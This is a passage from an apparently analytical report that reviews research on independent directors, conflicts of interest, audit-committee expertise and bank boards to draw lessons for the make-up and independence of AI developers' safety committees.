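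They also tested a two-tier board, in which insiders and watchdogs meet separately. It did better than a board with an insider majority but rejected many good projects. OpenAI's arrangement somewhat resembles this, since the SSC belongs to a different board from that of the company whose releases it can halt. An overseer of dangerous technology might reasonably accept some unnecessary rejections, but managers who face many may look for ways around the committee.

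### Where the laboratory board differs from an AI developer

Gillette and colleagues defend their use of students by citing market experiments in which students and professionals behaved alike. This answers part of the objection, but students who meet for a session may not behave like directors who have known the chief executive for years and hope to keep their seats.

The game differs from AI oversight in more important ways. The experimenters made the watchdogs loyal by tying their pay to what was good for the company, whereas a rule against consulting fees can only remove one reason for disloyalty. The insiders also knew for certain which projects were bad, while a developer's own researchers may not know whether a new model is dangerous.

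The watchdogs' threat to block everything was believable because the average project was harmful. Suppose instead that one AI release in 100 would do serious harm and each of the other 99 would bring a benefit of 1. A watchdog who knew nothing more would block every release only if the harm from the bad one exceeded 99. People's estimates of the possible harm range from far above that to far below it. A watchdog who thought it was far below would approve releases by default, and managers would have little reason to tell her anything.

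The experiment still supports letting overseers withhold approval until managers satisfy them. It suggests that outsiders can get honest recommendations without becoming experts, as long as they are able and willing to block a decision. It does not test whether they could evaluate technical evidence.

### Bias that remains when people are paid to be accurate

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) presents evidence that working for one side can be enough to bias an overseer, although most independence requirements assume that the bias comes from money. The researchers gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 professional auditors at a large US firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Half imagined that the company in each case had hired them, and half imagined that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's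 accounts 29% of the time, and the second group did so 21% of the time.

That difference is modest, but nobody's real income was at stake. The auditors also had reasons to be careful, since they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that closed after a criminal conviction. However, when the researchers asked for the auditors' own valuations, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant.

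The next experiment used real money and 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each advised by an agent, negotiated over a fictional company. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it was within $3 million of the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors.

Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both groups had read the same information. They underestimated how much their role had affected them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

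Some agents earned a fixed fee, some earned a share of the client's gains, and others could hope for future business from the client. Their private bias did not differ significantly between these arrangements. But with 56 agents split across six combinations of side and pay, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study is better evidence that bias can exist without a financial stake than that financial stakes are harmless.

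A third experiment, with another 112 people, paid every agent a fixed fee and varied how well the agents knew their clients. Sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, but the difference could have been due to chance. The agents were also overconfident. When they could bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, 57% did so, but only 25% of all estimates were that close.

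The bonus in these experiments did not remove the bias, whereas pay for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, perhaps because the tasks differed. A pollution auditor could be more accurate by taking the sample and reporting the result. The agents had nothing to measure and may have sincerely believed their estimates. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release involves both measurement and judgement. Bonuses or backchecks could improve the reporting of test results but might do little for the final judgement.

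Moore and colleagues conclude that removing partisan allegiances may be the only way to eliminate a conflict of interest. They acknowledge that their volunteers played invented roles and did not face the punishment for fraud that might restrain a professional. Even so, the results give a reason to separate roles. A safety committee member who also helps the developer prepare its public case for a release would be both advocate and judge, even if she received no fee for it. A role definition could forbid members from doing both.

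### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosing a conflict of interest is easier than removing it, and several bodies that oversee AI rely partly on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can backfire in two ways. People who learn that an adviser is biased generally do not discount the advice enough. The adviser may also exaggerate more, partly to offset the expected discount and partly because she feels she has given fair warning.

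Suppose an adviser thinks an object is worth $10 but gains if her client overvalues it. If she doesn't disclose this conflict, she says $12 and he believes her. If she does disclose it, she says $15 and he takes off $2. He then values the object at $13, which is further from the truth than his estimate without disclosure.

The same researchers returned to both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy added a concern for reputation in an experiment where advisers advised clients on the value of jars of coins. They too warn that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition may help less in AI oversight, because the developer often chooses the assessor while the public relies on the report.

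Not every experiment finds that disclosure does harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the bad effects in some experiments. But they argue that disclosure works best in the laboratory when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. An AI assessor with a tie to a developer is more likely to be sincere but slightly too generous, and readers of her report have no good way to work out how much to adjust for that.

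These experiments concern disclosure to the people who receive the advice. A member can also disclose her interests to someone who can exclude her from a decision instead of guessing how far to discount her opinion. The EU's published declarations of interests could serve both purposes, but only if an official reads them and acts on them.

People affected by a conflict-of-interest rule may be poor judges of which conflicts are serious enough for exclusion. Carnegie Mellon University describes research on how professionals assess conflict-of-interest policies for their own field and for others. The researchers found motivated bias, including among financial planners. If AI developers have the same bias, a company drafting independence rules for its own safety committee could sincerely regard a weak rule as reasonable.

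## Independent directors: what studies of company boards find

Real boards are harder to learn from than laboratory ones because nobody assigns directors to companies at random. Companies largely choose their own boards, and Black and Kim (2011) note in *The effect of board structure on firm value* that companies in developed countries tend to make their boards more independent after poor results. A simple comparison of companies with more and fewer independent directors can therefore make it look as if the new directors caused the poor results that led to their appointment.

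Suppose a company earns 2% a year on its assets, then adds three independent directors who help raise the figure to 4%. A healthier rival with a board of insiders earns 8%. Anyone comparing the two would find the lower return at the company with the more independent board, even though its new directors helped. Such comparisons can also overstate the benefit of independent directors, because a well-run company may both earn more and find it easier to recruit respected outsiders, who then get credit for results they did not produce.

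Bhagat and Black (1998), in *The Non-Correlation between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, studied a large sample of American public companies. Their results challenged the common belief that a board made up almost entirely of independent directors is important to good governance. Some other American studies have linked independent boards to worse performance, while studies in Korea and Taiwan have linked them to better. Black and Kim argue that none of these correlations can establish cause. The American results are still a reason to doubt that independence brings large and obvious benefits everywhere, but they can't rule out that it helps some companies or harms others.

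### Audit committees and company accounts

Studies of accounting come closer to measuring whether directors restrain managers. Company profits include accruals, which are income and costs recorded before cash changes hands, and managers have some discretion over them. Researchers call accruals "abnormal" when the state of the business does not explain them, and treat large abnormal accruals as a sign that managers may have adjusted the profits.

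Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, found smaller abnormal accruals at companies with more independent boards or audit committees. When companies made either body less independent, abnormal accruals rose sharply. Following the same company over time is better than comparing different companies because it removes many of the differences between them. But a chief executive who planned to manipulate the accounts might first get rid of the directors most likely to object, so the loss of independence might not have caused the rise in abnormal accruals. Later studies of American and French companies have not always found the same link.

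In a working-paper version, Klein found a significant relationship between audit committee independence and manipulation only among companies where independent directors made up less than a majority of the committee. Making the whole committee independent, as American rules now require, had no significant benefit. If that is right, replacing the last insider on a committee matters much less than preventing insiders from controlling it. Klein also found more manipulation where the chief executive sat on the committee that set executives' pay, and less where a large outside shareholder sat on the audit committee.

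### The American reforms of 2002 and 2003

Researchers could run a better test once the rules on independence changed. After changes to stock exchange listing rules in 1999 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, only independent directors could sit on a listed company's audit committee. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also required a majority of the whole board to be independent. Some companies already met these standards, but the rest had to appoint outsiders whether or not they were in trouble, so their new directors were not simply a response to bad results.

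*When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) used this difference to estimate the effect of adding independent directors. According to *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (Tung, 2011), the study compared how performance changed between 2000 and 2005 at companies that already complied with the rules in 2000 and at those that did not. On average, adding independent directors had no significant effect on performance.

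The average combined two opposite effects, which depended on how hard it was for outsiders to learn about the company. The researchers classed a company as hard to learn about if few stock analysts followed it, if the analysts' earnings forecasts disagreed, or if those forecasts turned out to be badly wrong. The table gives the results Tung reports for a 10% increase in the percentage of independent directors. Tobin's q is the market value of a company's assets divided by the cost of replacing them.

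| Measure of performance | Easiest quarter of companies to understand | Hardest quarter of companies to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's q | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual share return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

These are large effects for a change that might amount to one seat on a board of ten. They fit the friendly-boards model's prediction that independent directors do less good when they depend on managers for information. But the study doesn't show whether managers at companies that were harder for outsiders to assess kept quiet or whether outside directors failed to understand what they heard. The remedies differ, since better access to information solves only the first problem.

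Analysts are also an imperfect stand-in for directors. Tung points out that independent directors can see far more than analysts, so a company that investors find opaque may be clear enough to its own board. Managers can also influence analysts' forecasts by giving them more or less guidance. Armstrong, in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, suggests that companies can change how open they are to suit a particular board. If so, an opaque company could become more open after independent directors joined.

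An AI developer is probably one of the companies that outsiders find harder to understand. Much of what a safety overseer needs to know concerns unreleased models and internal tests, which outside analysts don't see and a newcomer to the field would struggle to interpret. On this evidence, adding independent directors to such a company without giving them a good source of information could achieve nothing or make decisions worse.

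### When only the label changed

Some companies met the new rules without replacing anyone, because the definition of independence let them reclassify some non-independent directors as independent even though those directors' relationships with the chief executive stayed largely the same. In *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), the business scholar Donald Bowen compares these companies with others that had to change their directors.

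Companies that only relabelled their directors significantly outperformed those that really changed their boards, the opposite of what we would expect if the old boards had been protecting bad managers. Bowen argues that companies fell into one group or the other effectively at random, so the forced changes caused the difference. He attributes it to replacing directors who knew the company well with directors who did not. After the reforms, the share of investment going to research, development and acquisitions was 28.3% higher at companies that had kept their directors.

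This working paper's conclusion is less favourable to the reforms than the average effect of roughly zero that Duchin and colleagues found. The two results are compatible if many of the companies that had to change were hard for outsiders to understand. *Are All Inside Directors the Same?* (2011) supports the idea that some insiders are valuable. Companies whose inside directors also sat on other companies' boards performed better and overstated their earnings less often. An outside seat may give insiders a reputation to protect with people other than the chief executive, though able people are also more likely to be offered one.

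Lower research spending hurts shareholders if the projects would have paid off. Whether it hurts the public depends on the project. A board that does not understand an AI developer's research might cut back on a dangerous training run, but it might just as easily cut safety research, since both would look expensive and uncertain.

### Korea's 50% rule

A reform in South Korea produced much better results for shareholders. After the 1997–98 financial crisis, the government required listed companies with assets above 2 trillion won, about $2 billion, to fill at least half their board seats with outside directors. These companies also needed a committee to nominate outside directors and an audit committee with an outside chair and at least two-thirds outside members. Smaller companies needed only 25% outside directors.

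The size threshold let Black and Kim compare companies that were similar except for the rule. They looked at share prices in the summer of 1999, when the government announced the main parts of the reform. The first draft with a size threshold set it at 1 trillion won, so they compared 54 companies with assets of 1 to 4 trillion won against 47 with assets of 0.5 to 1 trillion. Over the main announcements, the larger companies' shares rose about 15% relative to those of the smaller companies.

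Large companies' shares might have risen that summer for other reasons. To check this, the researchers looked at 428 large companies in Hong Kong, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, and found no similar rise. They also narrowed the comparison in Korea to the 18 companies just above the 1 trillion won threshold. These companies' shares gained 6.4% relative to the mid-sized group when the government first stated that threshold.

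Using the final threshold of 2 trillion won, Black and Kim estimated that the reform raised large companies' Tobin's q by about 14% relative to mid-sized companies by the end of 1999. The gain lasted through 2004, after investors had seen the new boards at work. Smaller companies that voluntarily adopted the main reforms rose in value by similar amounts.

Part of the 15% gain may be money that controlling owners could no longer take from other shareholders, which would raise the share price without the companies being better run or creating anything new. Large companies lobbied against the reform, which is consistent with their controlling owners expecting to lose by it. The researchers also found no near-term change in profits or growth that could explain the gain. They warn that the results may not apply outside Korea.

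The contrast with the United States may come from where each country started. Few Korean companies had any outside directors before 1998, while independent directors already dominated American boards. An eighth outsider is less likely to add anything than the first few, who can ask questions that nobody asked before. Korean investors may also have had more to fear from insiders, in which case even a modest check would have been worth a lot to them.

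### What happens when a director dies

A director's sudden death changes a board for reasons unrelated to how the company is doing. If investors thought the director was useful, the share price should fall. In *The value of independent directors*, Nguyen and Nielsen (2010) studied 229 sudden deaths of directors at American companies between 1994 and 2007, including 108 deaths of independent directors. After an independent director died, the company's shares fell by 0.85% on average, or about $35 million for a typical company in the study.

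Differences between directors are better evidence about independence than the average is. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2011), the share price reaction to a director's death was 1.8 percentage points more favourable if the current chief executive had appointed the director. That difference is about twice the average fall. Each year the director had served on the board made the reaction 0.16 points more favourable, so ten more years had almost the same effect as appointment by the chief executive. Shares fell further if the director had chaired the board, sat on the audit committee or held the deciding vote between insiders and outsiders.

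All of these directors had passed some formal test of independence, yet investors seem to have valued them very differently depending on who chose them and how long they had served. This is some of the best evidence that it matters who appoints directors, but it is evidence about investors' opinions, and investors seldom see what happens in a boardroom. A director who has served for 15 years may also be near retirement, in which case her death only brings forward a departure the company already expected.

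Fogel, Ma and Morck (2021), in *Powerful Independent Directors*, found that shares fell significantly when a powerful independent director died suddenly, but not when another independent director did. They measured directors' power by their position in social networks, since well-connected people can find things out and win support more easily. An independent director with few connections may therefore meet every test of independence and still have little influence. Connections outside the company could give an overseer sources of information that management does not control, although connections to the chief executive could have the opposite effect.

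In *Essays on the Value of CEOs and Directors* (2021), Tangaa Nielsen worked with one of the researchers from the American study to extend the method to 37 countries. The data covered 554 board seats held by independent directors who died suddenly. Share prices hardly moved on average, so the American result did not hold across the 37 countries as a whole.

A closer comparison was more favourable to independence. Some of the directors who died had been independent at one company and an insider, or someone with close ties, at another. Shares fell about 2.8 percentage points further at the companies where they had been independent. Differences in ability between directors cannot explain the gap, because the comparison involves the same person at different companies. But it includes few people. The 638 directors of all kinds in the sample held only 806 seats, so at most 168 of them held more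 than one.

Investors valued independent directors less where the law required companies to have them. In countries with a law or governance code calling for independent directors, the share price reaction to an independent director's death was 0.82 percentage points more favourable, and binding laws accounted for most of the difference. One explanation is that a death changes less where other independent directors remain and the company must soon appoint a replacement. Another is that companies required to have independent directors choose people who meet the definition and cause no trouble. The study can't separate the two, so it doesn't prove that such laws fail.

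Tangaa Nielsen also found that independent directors were worth more in countries with high accounting standards. This fits the American result on information, since good accounts let an outsider learn about a company without relying on its managers. Independent directors were worth less where the law allowed one person to be both chief executive and chair, which lets that person control the agenda of meetings where directors might object.

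Resignations are harder to interpret than deaths because directors choose when to leave. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* finds that after surprise departures, companies had worse results, more shareholder lawsuits and more corrections to their published accounts. Losing the director might have caused some of this, or the director might have seen it coming and left. Either way, outsiders would want to know promptly when a safety committee member resigns, even if she gives no reason.

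### Friends and appointees of the chief executive

Tung notes that eleven of Enron's fourteen directors were independent when the energy company collapsed. He suggests that the usual definitions of independence may be too lax because they focus on financial and family ties. Hwang and Kim tested this in a 2009 study of Fortune 100 companies between 1996 and 2005. They checked whether independent directors shared any of five things with the chief executive: a university attended at about the same time, military service, a region of birth, an academic discipline and an industry. A director who shared two or more counted as "socially dependent". Certain links through another director also counted.

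Boards with a majority of formally independent directors paid their chief executives about as much as other boards did. Pay was lower only when a majority of directors were also socially independent. Tung reports that total pay at those companies was $3.3 million lower on average, in a sample where the average chief executive received $12.8 million. Chief executives with socially dependent boards were also less likely to lose their jobs, and their pay fell less when the share price dropped.

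Audit committees showed a similar pattern. Even when every committee member was formally independent, the chief executive's bonus was about $734,000 higher if at least one member was socially dependent. The average bonus in the sample was $2.6 million.

A chief executive with a difficult job might both deserve higher pay and need friendly advisers on the board. Hwang and Kim tested this explanation by looking at companies' later results. If the extra pay reflected harder and more valuable work, companies that paid it should have done at least as well as others, but they did worse, which weak monitoring explains better. However, Tung observes that the study did not account for some other sources of influence, such as whether the directors joined the board after the chief executive took office.

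Tung cites earlier studies by other researchers that linked that kind of appointment to pay. Chief executives earned more when a larger share of the outside directors had joined after them, when the chair of the pay committee had joined the board after them, and when they sat on the committee that nominated directors. Directors' sense of obligation to the person who offered them the seat would explain all three findings. Bowen cites Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) for the point that a company can choose formally independent directors who support its executives or feel beholden to them.

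Counting directors who arrived after the chief executive is a rough way to measure this. A chief executive who has done well for 15 years will have seen most of the board replaced, and may have earned both the high pay and the board's confidence. The arrival date also doesn't show who chose the director, and one picked by an outside trust or a regulator doesn't owe her seat to the chief executive. The sudden-death study's results point in the same direction, and they are more persuasive here because the study followed what happened when chance removed a particular director.

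The findings on social ties are much harder to turn into a rule. Tung thinks that any list of disqualifying experiences would exclude some people who would be independent and miss others who would not. The problem would be acute at an AI developer, where a machine learning expert overseeing a chief executive trained in computer science could easily share both a discipline and an industry with him. Those two ties would make her socially dependent under Hwang and Kim's definition, and a rule based on it would bar many of the people best able to understand the models.

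Tung's alternative is to let judges examine particular relationships after a dispute arises. He cites a 2003 Delaware case in which the software company Oracle asked two Stanford professors to decide whether a lawsuit against its directors should go ahead. One of the directors being sued was a Stanford professor who had taught one of the two, and Oracle's chief executive had given the university millions of dollars. The court doubted that the pair could be impartial and refused their request to dismiss the lawsuit. The professors could still have counted as independent under the New York Stock Exchange's fixed tests.

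A judge can weigh details about a director's independence that no rule could list, but only if somebody has the right to sue. When a safety committee approves a risky model, the people the model endangers may have no such right. If labs disclosed who proposed each committee member and the member's personal ties to senior executives, outsiders could at least make a similar assessment without a lawsuit.

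### From shareholder value to safety

These studies measured share prices, profits, pay, dismissals and the quality of accounts. None counted accidents, product recalls or injuries, and a director who improved safety could score badly on some of the measures they did use. For example, if a director known for blocking profitable but dangerous AI releases died suddenly, investors might expect more releases and the share price might rise. A study using the sudden-death method would then find that she had been bad for the company, which could be true for its shareholders.

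Findings on pay and accounting are more applicable to AI safety boards because they concern whether directors will act against the wishes of the executive they oversee. However, a director who delays a profitable model may lack the shareholder support that a director has when refusing an executive a pay rise.

Some drawbacks of independence also matter less for a safety committee than for an ordinary board. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found closer monitoring at companies where most independent directors served on at least two of the three principal board committees. Those companies had lower excess pay, less manipulation of earnings and a stronger link between poor results and the chief executive's departure, but their boards gave weaker advice on strategy. An ordinary board has to balance monitoring against advice, whereas a committee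 whose only job is safety does not need to be good at business advice.

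## Required expertise: what studies of audit committees and bank boards find

A committee that only monitors can do without business advice, but it has to understand what it monitors. The reforms that made American audit committees independent also tried to give them financial expertise. Section 407 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act directs the SEC to require companies to disclose whether their audit committee has at least one "financial expert" and, if not, why not. A company can therefore comply without an expert if it explains why, although the New York Stock Exchange separately requires a member with accounting or financial management expertise.

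### Who counts as a financial expert

Congress left the SEC to define "financial expert". The SEC first proposed requiring experience as an accountant, auditor or senior finance officer, or in a similar role, as well as direct experience of preparing or auditing accounts. When the SEC (2003) adopted the final rule, it reported that this definition had drawn more comments than any other part of the proposal, most of them critical. Some companies wrote that nobody on their audit committee would qualify, even though they considered the committee exemplary. Other critics pointed out that audit committees oversee the accounts and do not prepare them.

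The final definition has five parts. Four require an expert to understand accounting principles and financial statements, be able to judge how a company applies those principles to its estimates and reserves, understand internal controls, and understand the work of an audit committee. The fifth part, which covers experience, changed the most. Analysing or evaluating accounts now counts as well as preparing or auditing them, and so does actively supervising people who do any of this. The table applies both versions of the definition to five hypothetical candidates, assuming each meets the other four parts.

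| Candidate | Proposed definition | Final definition |
|---|---|---|
| Former partner in an audit firm | Qualifies | Qualifies |
| Analyst who has examined companies' accounts for ten years | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| Chief executive who worked through accounting problems with her finance chief | Does not qualify | Qualifies |
| Chief executive who left the accounts to his finance chief | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |
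| Professor who has taught accounting but never worked with a company's accounts | Does not qualify | Does not qualify |

The SEC also dropped a requirement for experience with estimates and reserves like the company's own. Commenters had warned that in industries such as insurance, nearly everyone with that experience would have ties to a competitor. A rule that an AI overseer must have trained frontier models would have the same problem.

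The SEC refused to let a committee qualify by combining its members' skills. The Act refers to "at least one member" who is an expert, so one person must have all five attributes. The board decides who qualifies, and the company must name the expert and disclose whether that person is independent of management. Some commenters feared that courts would hold a named expert to a higher standard than other members, and that this would discourage good candidates. The rule therefore provides that being named as the expert adds no duties or liability.

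Companies quickly began naming financial experts on their boards. Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005) gives figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The share of boards that identified a financial expert rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% a year later, and the number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Much of this increase was probably relabelling, because the disclosure rule only took effect during 2003 and a qualified director could already have been on the committee for years. But companies also recruited new directors, since nearly half of the experts who were new to audit committees were also new to the board.

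### Accountants, chief executives and status

Investors seem to have preferred the narrower definition. In *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards*, DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005) measured share returns over the three days around 702 appointments of outside directors to audit committees, all before the Sarbanes-Oxley rules took effect. Share prices rose when the new member was an accounting expert but did not react when the member was an expert only in the broader sense, such as a former chief executive. The rise was concentrated at companies that already had fairly strong governance, and DeFond and colleagues conclude that expertise helps only when both the expert and the company have characteristics that let the company use it.

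An earlier study, *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, also found a positive reaction to financial expertise in 136 announcements between 1990 and 2001. Both studies, like those of directors' deaths, measure only investors' opinions. The companies also chose these experts freely, and a company that appoints an accountant because it wants one may listen to her more than a company that only needs to name an expert in its annual report.

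Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013), in *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, looked for effects of this expertise on the accounts themselves. They used 29,074 company-years (one company observed for one year) from 2001 to 2008. They recorded an "irregularity" in 2.8% of company-years, counting any year for which the government alleged intentional misconduct in the accounts or the company settled a shareholder lawsuit over them.

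The average share of audit committee members with financial expertise rose from 48.7% to 59.5% over the period. The final definition also counted people with supervisory experience as experts, but their share stayed about the same. The growth came from accountants and finance specialists. Committees did not get bigger, so these experts apparently replaced other members. The new accounting experts tended to have lower status, which the researchers measured by seats on other public companies' boards, seats on private companies' boards, and degrees from elite institutions. They classed a committee as having high relative status if its lead over the chief executive and finance chief was above the median on all three measures.

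Expertise alone had no significant link with irregularities. Companies whose committees combined it with high relative status were between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points less likely to have an irregularity, a reduction of 18% to 46% from the average rate. The researchers suggest that managers hesitate to deceive people who can spot a false figure and won't back down when they do. The combination made no difference to honest accounting errors, which supports this explanation because deterrence shouldn't affect unintentional mistakes.

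The effect is less impressive than it sounds. The lower figure is the sum of two estimates. High relative status alone raised the chance of an irregularity by 2.1 points, and combining it with expertise lowered the chance by 2.6 points if every member was an expert. By a rough calculation from those estimates, a high-status committee with 60% experts, about the average in 2008, would be around 0.5 points more likely to have an irregularity than a similar committee without high status. The study also counts only detected misconduct.

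When Badolato and colleagues separated the types of expertise, supervisory experience was the only type that reduced irregularities when combined with status. This does not fit well with the investors' preference for accountants. One possible reason is that accounting skill helps a committee member find an error, but confronting a chief executive about it takes the confidence of someone who has held that job. An AI safety committee could have the same difficulty with a young researcher who understands a model thoroughly but has never contradicted anyone as prominent as the company's chief executive. A rule can't sensibly require elite degrees or multiple board seats, but it can give that researcher some of the protection that status provides through a fixed term and a right to have her objection recorded.

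### Bank boards in the financial crisis

The banking crisis of 2007 and 2008 tested whether expert overseers prevent large losses. *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence* (Hau and Thum, 2009) examined 593 members of the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks. These boards appoint and monitor a bank's managers but don't run the bank. Hau and Thum scored each member on 14 yes-or-no questions about education, finance experience and management experience. For example, someone who had traded bonds at a New York bank in 1995 would get five of the six points for finance experience.

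Board members at private banks averaged 1.51 points out of six for finance, compared with 0.39 at state-owned banks. Politicians and officials held many of the seats at the state-owned banks, and almost none of them had financial experience. Adjusted for size, losses and write-downs were about three times as large at the state-owned banks as at the private ones.

Across the 25 banks with usable figures, a board finance score one standard deviation higher was associated with losses about 37% lower relative to assets. The researchers report 46% because they treat a difference in logarithms as a percentage. Education and general management experience had no significant link with losses.

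A reckless chief executive might have both caused a bank's losses and arranged for an ignorant board. To address this, Hau and Thum repeated the analysis using only the differences in board competence that state ownership and political appointments could explain, since a chief executive controls neither, and the result held. This method is valid only if state ownership affects losses through the board's competence alone, but observers at the time thought that state-owned banks also bought risky securities to make up for lacking a sound business. With 25 banks, the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

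American banks showed nearly the opposite pattern. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk and performed slightly better before the crisis, but did worse during it.

In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues described data on between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. They counted directors as experts if they worked in finance, held a finance role at another kind of company, taught a relevant subject or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none. At the onset of the crisis, two of JP Morgan Chase's 12 independent directors were experts.

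In their 2011 summary, Minton and colleagues report that large banks with more financial expertise on their boards entered the crisis with less capital to absorb losses, though with no greater exposure to property. Banks whose boards were more independent took less risk. The researchers found no evidence that powerful chief executives had picked experts to rubber-stamp a risky strategy, but they could not rule out that banks that wanted to take more risk had recruited financiers for that reason. They also note that a study measuring expertise by years of banking experience reached very different results.

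Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. More financial expertise on the board went with more risk and no better performance, which they attribute to overconfident entrepreneurs on the boards. The contrast in findings therefore isn't simply between Germany and the United States.

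### How both findings can be true

A bank's owners can lose only what they put in. Suppose they have put in 10 and the rest of the bank's money comes from depositors and other lenders. Managers propose two investments, each with a one-in-ten chance of losing 60. Otherwise, the first earns 1 and the second earns 6. If either investment loses 60, the owners bear 10 and depositors, lenders or taxpayers bear the other 50.

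| Investment | Average result for the owners | Average result for everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| Second | +4.4 | −0.6 |

Directors who understand the odds will reject the first investment. They will approve the second if they serve the owners and reject it if they serve everyone. Directors who don't understand the odds may approve both investments because they trust the managers, or reject both because they distrust anything complicated.

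The effect of adding an expert therefore depends on whom she replaces and whose interests she serves. An expert reduces losses if the old member trusted managers who were buying securities that were bad even for the owners, which fits the findings on large German banks. But if the old member was cautious out of ignorance, an expert loyal to shareholders may approve a gamble that pays them well in most years. Minton and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results, and suggest that familiarity with complex products may also have made experts more comfortable with them. None of these studies measured the directors' aims, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

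Like a bank's owners, an AI developer's investors can lose only what their shares are worth, while a catastrophe could cost the public far more. An expert who serves those investors might recognise a small chance of disaster and still judge a release worthwhile. Experts therefore need a role definition that gives weight to losses investors don't bear. OpenAI's mission-only rule for safety decisions does this more firmly than Anthropic's balancing rule.

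### Germany's qualification law

Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board to have, as a whole, the knowledge, skills and experience it needs. BaFin, the financial regulator, can check members' qualifications and reject candidates. In *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, Hau, Radach and Thum (2024) used the same 14 questions to score the boards again in 2023, covering the 17 banks that remained after closures and mergers.

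Most scores had risen only slightly, and part of the rise in education probably reflects the growing number of graduates. Banks that had scored well on finance in 2008 mostly still did, and the public banks were still far behind. BaFin had rejected very few candidates since 2010, and the small improvement in scores suggests this was not because banks had stopped proposing weak ones. Hau and colleagues blame the wording of BaFin's guidance, which requires that a person understand the bank's business and be able to assess its risks. This is hard to disprove about anyone with a respectable career.

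Their paper also reviews later research and reports that the vast majority of studies link competent boards to better results. But the review's table omits the American study by Minton and colleagues and the study of German cooperatives, so the evidence is more divided than the review suggests.

### Risk experts and cyber experts

After the crisis, section 165(h) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required listed American bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee with at least one expert in risk management. Most of these companies already had such a committee. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $50 billion.

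This rule is stricter than section 407 because a bank can't comply by explaining why it has no expert. But its definition of an expert is much looser, requiring only experience in identifying, assessing and managing the risks of large, complex firms, with no list like the SEC's five attributes. A former trader who made large gambles throughout their career could qualify. The Federal Reserve's rules require the committee's chair to be independent, but the expert can be a different member, so a bank can comply without having anyone who is both independent and an expert.

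In 2022 the SEC considered a third kind of expert when it proposed that companies disclose whether any director had cybersecurity expertise, and if so, who and what kind. Companies would not have had to appoint such a director. Supporters argued that cyberattacks had become a serious risk to investors, who had no easy way to tell whether a board could question its managers about them. Opponents replied that disclosure would pressure companies to appoint a specialist, as it largely had with financial experts. They also said that few such specialists were available, that smaller companies would struggle to recruit them, and that appointing someone with one narrow skill would take a seat from someone with broader judgement.

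In July 2023 the SEC dropped the proposal. It accepted that managers do most of the cyber defence work and that directors with general experience of risk and strategy can often oversee them without being specialists. The final rules instead require companies to describe how the board oversees cyber risk and what expertise the responsible managers have.

The studies partly support each side. General management experience made no detectable difference to German banks' losses, which favours specialists, but in the study of audit committees, supervisory experience backed by status was associated with fewer irregularities. The SEC's reasoning is also easier to accept for cybersecurity than for AI releases. Managers and directors both want to keep hackers out, so a director who can't follow the details risks little by trusting the managers. But an AI developer's managers may want a release that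 the overseers ought to stop, so trusting them could be much riskier.

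## Regulators, scientific panels and courts: do written rules hold?

Governments have written membership rules for public offices for much longer than AI developers have, and some of those rules have been severely tested. One sets the qualifications for the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters. When Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, the law did not require the agency's head to have any particular experience. A Senate committee later concluded that the administrator at the time had lacked the necessary leadership skills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Qualifications for Executive Branch Positions* (2015). In 2006 Congress required future administrators to have knowledge of and "demonstrated ability" in emergency management and homeland security, and at least five years in executive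 roles.

President George W. Bush signed the law but objected in writing that the rule excluded many of the best-qualified people. He said the government would interpret the rule consistently with the president's constitutional power of appointment, which left him room to ignore it. Three senators urged him to reconsider.

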